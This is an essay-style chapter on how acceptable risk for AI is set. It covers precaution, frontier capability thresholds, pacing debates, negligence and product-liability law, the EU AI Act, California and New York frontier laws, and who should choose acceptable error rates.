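Because the calculations depend so heavily on guesses, some people prefer a rule that doesn't require calculation. The best known is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version is easy to accept, but it doesn't specify how much to do. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its defenders prove it safe.

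Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that caution has risks too, so the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids whatever anyone proposes, including the precaution. Bostrom lists some risks of pausing AI development. Work might move to less careful companies or to the military, or computers might keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle of avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This helps only if one option's worst outcome is worse than the others', and people who think superintelligence could protect humanity from engineered pandemics believe that extinction is possible whether or not it is built.

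Another approach is to set a limit that no benefit can justify crossing. Jackson and colleagues trace such red lines in AI to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of managing them. A fixed limit protects people from being swayed by clever arguments and optimistic estimates, and it makes breaches easier to spot. But a ban on any chance of extinction would run into Nozick's problem with rights, since almost any powerful technology has some chance of contributing to extinction. The limit therefore has to specify either a forbidden act, such as releasing a system that can copy itself beyond its owner's control, or a maximum probability, which requires someone to estimate the actual risk.

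People can also try to keep their options open by delaying a launch, because they can still launch later but cannot undo an extinction. Suppose a system is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 20% chance of killing everyone. Launching it now carries a 10% risk of extinction. If a year of testing would show which it is, and five more years of work on a dangerous system would cut the risk to 2%, then someone alive today has about a 96% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 90% if it launches now.

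The advantage depends on the test being informative and on someone acting on the result. Waiting isn't fully reversible either, because people die in the meantime and a temporary pause can become permanent. Still, this approach seems the most useful of the alternatives, because it gives people a reason to seek evidence instead of arguing over guesses.

### Thresholds for frontier models

Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds. A company names something a model might be able to do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards or a halt if the model can do it. Risk thresholds instead limit the probability of a given amount of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to apply reliably. It recommends that companies choose a risk threshold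 first, use it to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. If 100 people a year would attempt one with the model's help, each may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 3 million attempts without a success. Aviation regulators, who have a one-in-a-billion target, can at least use records from real flights. Testers can't stage millions of attacks, but they can check whether the model helps people with the steps an attack would need.

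*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks in January 2026. Several mention zero-days, software flaws that the makers don't yet know about.

| Developer | A threshold for cyberattacks, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
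| Anthropic | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, beyond what public tools allow |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish |
| Magic | Makes finding zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker |
| xAI | None yet; relies on the model refusing |

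Apart from Magic's tenfold figure, these thresholds contain hardly any numbers, and none includes a minimum probability of attack. The words "greatly" and "sophisticated" leave a company a lot of room to decide that its own model is below the threshold. Jackson and colleagues would connect the thresholds to probabilities by splitting an attack into steps. For a phishing campaign, these might be writing a convincing message, reaching the victim and stealing the password. Each step's probability depends on the steps before it, and analysts update the estimates as they get data from tests and real incidents.

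Amazon's threshold compares the model with tools people already have. This is sensible up to a point, because withholding information that any library provides protects nobody. But the risk can grow unnoticed over many releases. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each one passes the test.

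Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write their own criteria for accepting risk. They normally define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and may add probability estimates. They must also leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define this and that experts haven't agreed on it. Ziosi and colleagues found that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs from established risk management, where an organisation decides what risk it will accept before it analyses the product.

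By late 2026 the leading developers were also discussing limits on how fast they build new models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's leaders want labs to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report.

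### The dispute over pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. In September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI improves itself. According to Parekh, the proposed legal wait before a new model could help build the next one is 60 to 90 days. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

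Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He also objects to treating the danger as a dice roll with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how carefully people build the systems. This is a fair criticism of Jones's first model, where δ never changes, but we still need to estimate how much a given delay would lower the risk.

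About 15 million people, or 0.19% of the world's population, die every 90 days. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths and that a 90-day wait would postpone it by the full 90 days, assumptions that favor the critics of delay. Counting only people alive now, a rough calculation suggests the wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about a fifth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10%, that is less than a fiftieth of it, which a careful round of testing could plausibly achieve. If the risk is 1%, testing would have to remove about a fifth of it, which is much harder. If there were several waits in a row, each would have to reduce the risk enough to justify its own delay.

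Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban work on superintelligence worldwide. Bostrom says they consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds it. Even Bostrom's simplest model would favour a halt if the risk were above 97%, so they may disagree with him about the size of the risk and how quickly research would reduce it, rather than about values. A halt would also need countries to agree. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one, because more capable systems will make the danger visible.

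Others think even Amodei's plan is too slow. President Trump has warned that tighter rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. A delay can raise the total risk if only careful developers observe it. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless developer's has a 10% chance, and the careful developer is 90% likely to finish first. The overall risk is 5.5%. If waiting cuts the careful developer's risk to 4% but also its chance of finishing first to 70%, the overall risk rises to 5.8%. If both developers wait, the careful one keeps its lead and the risk falls, so the critics' argument against slowing down alone also supports a coordinated slowdown.

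Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. His objection is a good reason to examine who would gain from each rule, since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but a rule that helps Anthropic could still lower the risk.

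The length of the wait would be the easiest part of the plan to improve with evidence. Amodei would have developers wait once they have the new model to study, which is when Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest. If testers find most of a model's dangerous behaviour in the first two weeks, Anthropic's 14 days would do nearly as much good as 90. If serious problems emerge only after months of use, 90 days would be too short.

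## What level of safety does the law require?

Courts were deciding how much care people owe one another long before AI existed, and they have rarely required absolute safety. Most legal tests require reasonable safety, but they differ in how they weigh the cost of a safeguard, who must prove what, and whether they produce a number.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Under the law of negligence, someone who carelessly injures another person has to pay compensation. The best-known attempt to express carelessness in algebra is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor after two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat,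 but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the sinking.

Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if

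B < P × L

Hand didn't put any numbers into the formula. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The owner could therefore recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

To apply the formula to AI, suppose a company's app answers questions about medicines for 100,000 people, and there is a 20% chance each year that a wrong answer kills one of them. The company can add three safeguards, one after another. The figures are invented, except for the official US value of $14.2 million per death.

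| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a death | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that checks doses | $1.5 million | Falls from 20% to 5% | $2.13 million |
| Pharmacists review risky answers | $600,000 | Falls from 5% to 1% | $568,000 |
| Pharmacists review every answer | $2 million | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $71,000 |

The company owes its users the dose checker, because it costs $1.5 million and would prevent $2.13 million in expected harm. It doesn't owe them either kind of review. The formula has to compare a safeguard's cost with the harm it would prevent, not with all the harm that remains. Once the dose checker is running, the remaining expected harm is $710,000 (5% of $14.2 million). Reviewing risky answers would cost less than that, at $600,000, but would remove only $568,000 of the harm.

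The burden of precautions also includes lost usefulness. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that courts in English-speaking countries consider four factors: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. For a chatbot, the fourth factor would include refusals of harmless requests.

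In theory, the formula sets a limit on spending for each safeguard. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, courts rarely calculate this limit because the probabilities and values are too uncertain, and mostly look for an obvious mismatch between the risk and the precautions. The injured person has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. This can be very hard with AI, since the evidence about what the company knew and which safeguards it rejected is usually in the company's files.

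Under a negligence rule, users also bear the risk that remains after a company takes the precautions the formula requires. If the company installs the dose checker and a user dies anyway, the company owes the family nothing.

### Defective products

People injured by a defective product can often sue without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In the United States, if one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack, the manufacturer is liable for any injury the crack causes, however careful it was. But copies of a piece of software are normally identical, so most complaints about AI concern its design. American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective.

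Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Many courts require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which makes the test similar to the Hand formula. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has required the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury. The medicines company would then have to justify leaving out the pharmacists, which it could do with the figures in the table if a jury accepted them.

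Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The injured person has to prove this, and the test doesn't set a numerical limit on errors. It works well for a kettle that explodes, but few people have a settled idea of how often a chatbot should be wrong. Consumers may also expect more than any product can deliver, as did the women in Stockholm who expected AI to make no mistakes. Advertising can raise expectations further, so a company that exaggerates its product's safety makes the test harder for that product to pass.

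Two recent cases in Florida involved such claims. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had reached for a dropped phone, and the car ran through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had overstated what the system could do. Tesla blamed the driver. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

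In May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando allowed most of a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

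Neither case established an acceptable error rate. The Tesla verdict settled who should pay for one crash, and another jury could reach a different result about the same software. Such cases do show developers that poor warnings and exaggerated advertising are expensive.

### The Ford Pinto memo

Both the Hand formula and the risk-utility test reward companies for comparing costs with benefits. The most famous company document that did so is a Ford analysis from 1973. It considered a change that would reduce fires from leaking fuel:

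| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones presented the memo as Ford's reason for not fixing the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when hit from behind. Many people still know that version of the story, but the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that it is largely wrong. Ford wrote the analysis for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a new rule. The figures covered cars and light trucks across the American market, not just Pintos, and concerned fuel leaks in rollovers,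 not rear-end collisions. The value of $200,000 per death came from the regulator's estimates.

The memo therefore isn't evidence that Ford put a price on Pinto drivers' lives and decided to let them die, but it does show how much the result depends on the value given to a life. The change would have been worth its cost if each life had been valued at about $690,000 or more. Today's value of $14.2 million is equivalent to nearly $2 million in 1973 prices, so the same calculation would now strongly favour the change.

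Juries may punish a company for doing a cost-benefit analysis of safety at all. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service short accounts of a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to award higher punitive damages if the company had done a cost-benefit analysis first. Awards also tended to be higher if the analysis had used a higher value of life, perhaps because people took that value as a starting point for the punishment. The effect may be weaker in real trials, where jurors hear both sides and deliberate.

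If companies expect this reaction, they have a reason not to write their calculations down. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found a similar problem in Europe, where regulators wanted makers of medical devices to reduce risks regardless of cost. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. This is a bad outcome because companies still weigh money against safety, but outsiders can no longer check how.

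### Gross disproportion in Britain

British safety law favours safety more strongly than the Hand formula does. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when an unsupported section of the side of an underground road collapsed. The law required the Coal Board to make its roads secure as far as was reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

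The employer also has to prove the disproportion. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same rule in criminal cases, so a company that says a safeguard wasn't reasonably practicable has to prove it. Engineers call the resulting standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

If the medicines company had to meet this standard, it would owe its users more than under the Hand formula. Having pharmacists review risky answers costs about 1.06 times as much as the harm it prevents, which is far from gross disproportion. Having them review every answer costs 28 times as much, so the company could probably refuse. No official ratio sets the point at which a disproportion becomes gross. In the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public,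 it suggested a factor of two where the risk was low and ten where it was high.

The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has published numbers for the risk itself. Its guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests these limits for a person's yearly chance of death:

| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Normally unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

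Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if it is kept as low as reasonably practicable. Workers have a higher limit partly because they get something in return for the danger. The limits are guidelines, and the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions applies even to risks below one in a million.

Without the dose checker, each user of the medicines app has a 1 in 500,000 yearly chance of dying from a wrong answer (20% divided by 100,000). The dose checker reduces this to 1 in 2 million, which is broadly acceptable. But an app with the same individual risk and 100 million users would kill about 50 people a year. The regulator's separate guideline for disasters would not cover these deaths, because it applies to single accidents. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

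These numbers come from industries such as mining and chemicals, which have much longer accident records than AI, but they at least show that a regulator can publish limits without causing an outcry. Self-driving cars have their own safety standard under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and those built into products such as medical devices. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) describes Article 9 as a backup that deals with the risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight.

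The current text of *Article 9*, on the European Commission's website, requires companies to manage risks so that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes that judgment. Since companies certify most high-risk systems themselves, the company that wants to sell the system will usually be the first to decide.

The wording is a compromise. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, would have required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable because a company can always add one more safeguard. The Commission had insisted on a similar rule for medical devices, and the bodies that certify them complained that they didn't know where companies could stop. In practice, meeting current industry standards came to count as doing everything possible. Unelected industry insiders write most of those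 standards, so they ended up deciding how safe a device had to be, even though the rule seemed to exclude cost and politics.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred amendments from the European Parliament that would require companies to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and any remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They acknowledged the serious objection that companies would settle every doubt in favour of lower costs. In response, they proposed giving safety more weight than cost, involving the people affected, and having regulators issue guidance. They also suggested the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test as a third option.

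The final text adopted "technically feasible" but left out "reasonably" before "judged" and the Parliament's reference to consulting outsiders. It also adopted a limit proposed by national governments, so Article 9 covers only risks that companies can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information. The two phrases can conflict. If a design change is technically possible but ruinously expensive, a strict reading could require the company to make it, while a lenient reading could place the risk outside the article. The lenient reading seems more sensible, because the strict one brings back the problem with "as far as possible". For the medicines app, the strict reading could require any feasible improvement to the software, but neither reading clearly requires pharmacists, since companies must add such controls only "where appropriate".

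Article 9 doesn't set an error rate either. Companies must define "probabilistic thresholds" that suit their system's purpose before testing the system against them. A maker of fracture detectors could choose to miss at most 10% of fractures or at most 25%, but would have to defend its choice to regulators. It must also document its risk management, though an authority can fine it only after finding a breach.

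None of this binds companies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that has lawfully sold a system before the applicable date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. The delay therefore gives companies a reason to release systems early and avoid significant design changes, which may discourage some safety improvements.

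### The new Product Liability Directive

Another European law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. In Germany, the new rules will cover apps and AI systems from that date, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

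A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the word "entitled" lets a court ignore unrealistic hopes. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. That could matter for a company that sells safety filters, since every harmful request that gets through is such a failure. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a developer isn't liable just because a rival's model makes fewer errors.

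The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier than it usually is in a negligence case. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. Once Article 9 applies, courts may presume that a system is defective if the company breaches that article.

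Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. It protects a developer from liability for a new failure that nobody could have discovered, but not for an error rate that the developer measured before release. A known error rate isn't automatically a defect, though. A court would have to decide whether users were entitled to expect fewer errors, and the directive sets no numerical threshold.

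The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudster using a chatbot would have to rely on other laws. People whose harmless requests a chatbot refuses will rarely have a claim either. A developer that worries mainly about lawsuits therefore has a reason to set its filters too strictly.

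The European Commission also proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help victims who sue over AI under ordinary fault-based rules, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the European Parliament argued in October over reviving it. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be held responsible for harm, as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply is weak for people AI has already injured, because parts of the Act don't apply yet and its risk-management rules don't provide compensation.

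### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

Liability works poorly when the possible harm is larger than a company could ever pay for. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the loss would be $142 billion, so the expected harm is $142 million. Under the Hand formula, the developer should buy a $50 million safeguard that removes the risk. But it can't lose more than the $2 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. If it cares only about profit, it won't buy the safeguard. This is a strong reason for rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

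California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law of its kind for frontier AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing such risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation but must prove the violation in court.

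SB 53 lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. They define their own thresholds and describe what they will do when a model reaches them. Britain's guideline for disasters, like SB 53, starts at about 50 victims, but it also sets a maximum probability, which SB 53 does not. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a lax plan and following it. Publication still makes a lax plan easier to criticise, and if the developer breaks a promise in the plan, a victim's lawyers could use that as evidence of negligence.

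Legislators in both states first passed bills that set a standard closer to negligence. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

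An "unreasonable risk" standard, though it wouldn't have set a number either, would have let a court find that a developer's own threshold was too high. Without it, these laws let a state punish a developer for breaking its plan or hiding an incident, but not for openly accepting too much risk.

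## Who sets acceptable error rates, and who should?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason why technical expertise alone can't settle an acceptable error rate. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

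Engineers make the same kind of choice when they test an AI system. Suppose a developer wants to release a medical chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of its answers. If the chatbot must answer 300 test questions without giving dangerous advice, one that fails 1% of the time will still pass about one time in 20. Raising the number of questions to 460 cuts that to about one time in 100. But a much safer chatbot that fails only 0.1% of the time will then pass 63% of the time instead of 74%. Statistics can't determine which test is better.

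Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject claims. They can report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. This is good advice for engineers, but value judgments can affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas gave the example of researchers checking for tumours in the livers of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Some slides are borderline, and a researcher who counts those as healthy makes the chemical look safer. People who test chatbots make a similar judgment when they decide whether an answer was dangerous or just unhelpful.

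Rudner's argument allows a role for experts but doesn't settle who should make the value judgement. At present, companies, hospitals, committees, governments and courts share this choice.

### Developers

Waymo runs its own checks before it makes a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria, covering the cars' performance, known risks and the company's ability to spot new ones. An internal steering committee and a Safety Board help decide whether the residual risk meets targets set in advance. The approach dates back to at least 2020, when Waymo promised in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* to enter new environments when its own methods supported "a determination of readiness".

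Waymo itself judges whether its cars are ready. It knows them better than anyone else does and can act quickly when something goes wrong, as it did when it paused its freeway rides. However, it also earns money if it decides the cars are ready. Its record on city streets suggests that its judgement there has been sound, but another company could follow the same procedure with laxer targets. Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

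Developers of frontier AI have even more freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety plans of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

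The companies' plans were especially weak on how much risk to accept. No company documented a process for deciding this, and almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned using relevant research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves asking the people at risk. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

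These scores rate companies' written plans rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short plan would score badly. They also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's plan, and SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, had helped write the third-ranked plan, from the Emirati company G42. Still, a company that had consulted the public about acceptable risk would have had little reason to leave that out of its plan.

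A company can also rewrite its own limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's plan contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 dropped them. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a limit does little to restrain a company that can remove it after seeing test results.

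### Hospitals and standards bodies

A hospital that can adjust its AI system's threshold is closer to the patients than the manufacturer is, and its staff know whether they have time to check more alarms. When Rudolph and colleagues lowered the threshold in Munich, the system found 16 more patients with fluid around the lungs and raised 24 more false alarms. A hospital with radiologists on duty all night could easily check those alarms, while a small clinic might have to take a doctor away from other patients.

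A hospital saves money when its AI raises fewer alarms for staff to check, but its patients bear the harm from missed diagnoses. Patients rarely know that there is a threshold for raising an alarm. If neighbouring hospitals choose different thresholds, someone with a faint abnormality could be diagnosed at one and sent home untreated from the other.

Standards bodies can prevent such differences by writing one requirement for everyone. In aviation, as Levy and Perl explain, engineers use a guideline called ARP 4754 to work out how critical each aircraft function is and how often it may fail. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to functions such as flight control. Experts refined the system over decades, and a manufacturer can't quietly adopt a weaker limit for its own aircraft.

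One weakness of technical standards is that the experts who write them often come from the companies that have to follow them, as with European medical devices. Standards can also be slow to catch up with new technology. Aviation's software rules rely on engineers reading and tracing the code, which works poorly for a neural network because no readable rule explains its behaviour. EUROCAE, a European standards organisation, has set up a working group with the EU's aviation regulator to find another method.

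### Regulators

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

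The rule of three shows how much the state can learn from these reviews. If the doctor finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the state can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit is 0.6%, which would still allow up to 600 serious errors if the system went on to treat 100,000 people. The chance of finding no errors at all depends on the true rate:

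| True rate of serious errors | No errors in first 100 patients | No errors in first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The reviews would therefore almost certainly expose a system that often makes serious mistakes, but would probably miss a problem that affects one patient in 1,000. If a doctor then checked 20 patients a week, it would take about two and a half years to get from 500 patients to the 3,000 needed for a limit of 0.1%. These figures assume that the doctor recognises every error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

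This schedule is probably good enough for acne, because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so even a bad mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. It would be much too short for a drug with rare fatal side effects. Utah's pilot shows that the main strength of regulators is that they can require safeguards before anyone is hurt and loosen them as evidence arrives. Their weakness is that early evidence comes from few patients. Someone also has to decide how many mistakes should stop the pilot, which can't be worked out from the rule of three.

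### Courts and insurers

Courts usually get involved only after somebody has been hurt, which is too late to protect that person. The Miami jury in the Tesla case heard the injured side's account at length, which a company's safety board may never do. But a jury sees one crash, and it doesn't hear from people who would have been hurt if the company had released its product later.

Insurers handle many claims, so they can charge more for a system that crashes more often. This gives its owner a reason to reduce errors even if no one sets a limit. But setting premiums this way requires good data. According to a summary on the UK Parliament's website, insurers of driverless cars will need timed records from the vehicle showing whether the system was active. Premiums reflect only losses that lead to claims, so an insurer has little reason to care about a chatbot's needless refusals or a cyclist's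 fear of driverless traffic.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has spent several years asking in public how safe a driverless car must be. In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published a joint report on the subject. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three standards they considered:

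- As safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- As safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault.
- Safer overall than the average human driver.

These standards can allow very different numbers of crashes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that average drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance and careful ones have 56, half of which are other people's fault. The first standard would allow 56 crashes, the second 28 and the third 99. Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard, which left the choice to a politician.

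The government at the time proposed the first standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions, so the 39% were not all asking for greater safety. People who answer a consultation on driverless cars are also unlikely to be typical of those who will share the road with the cars.

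The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles with two aims: authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the cars than without them. This is a minimum, and the government can set a higher standard.

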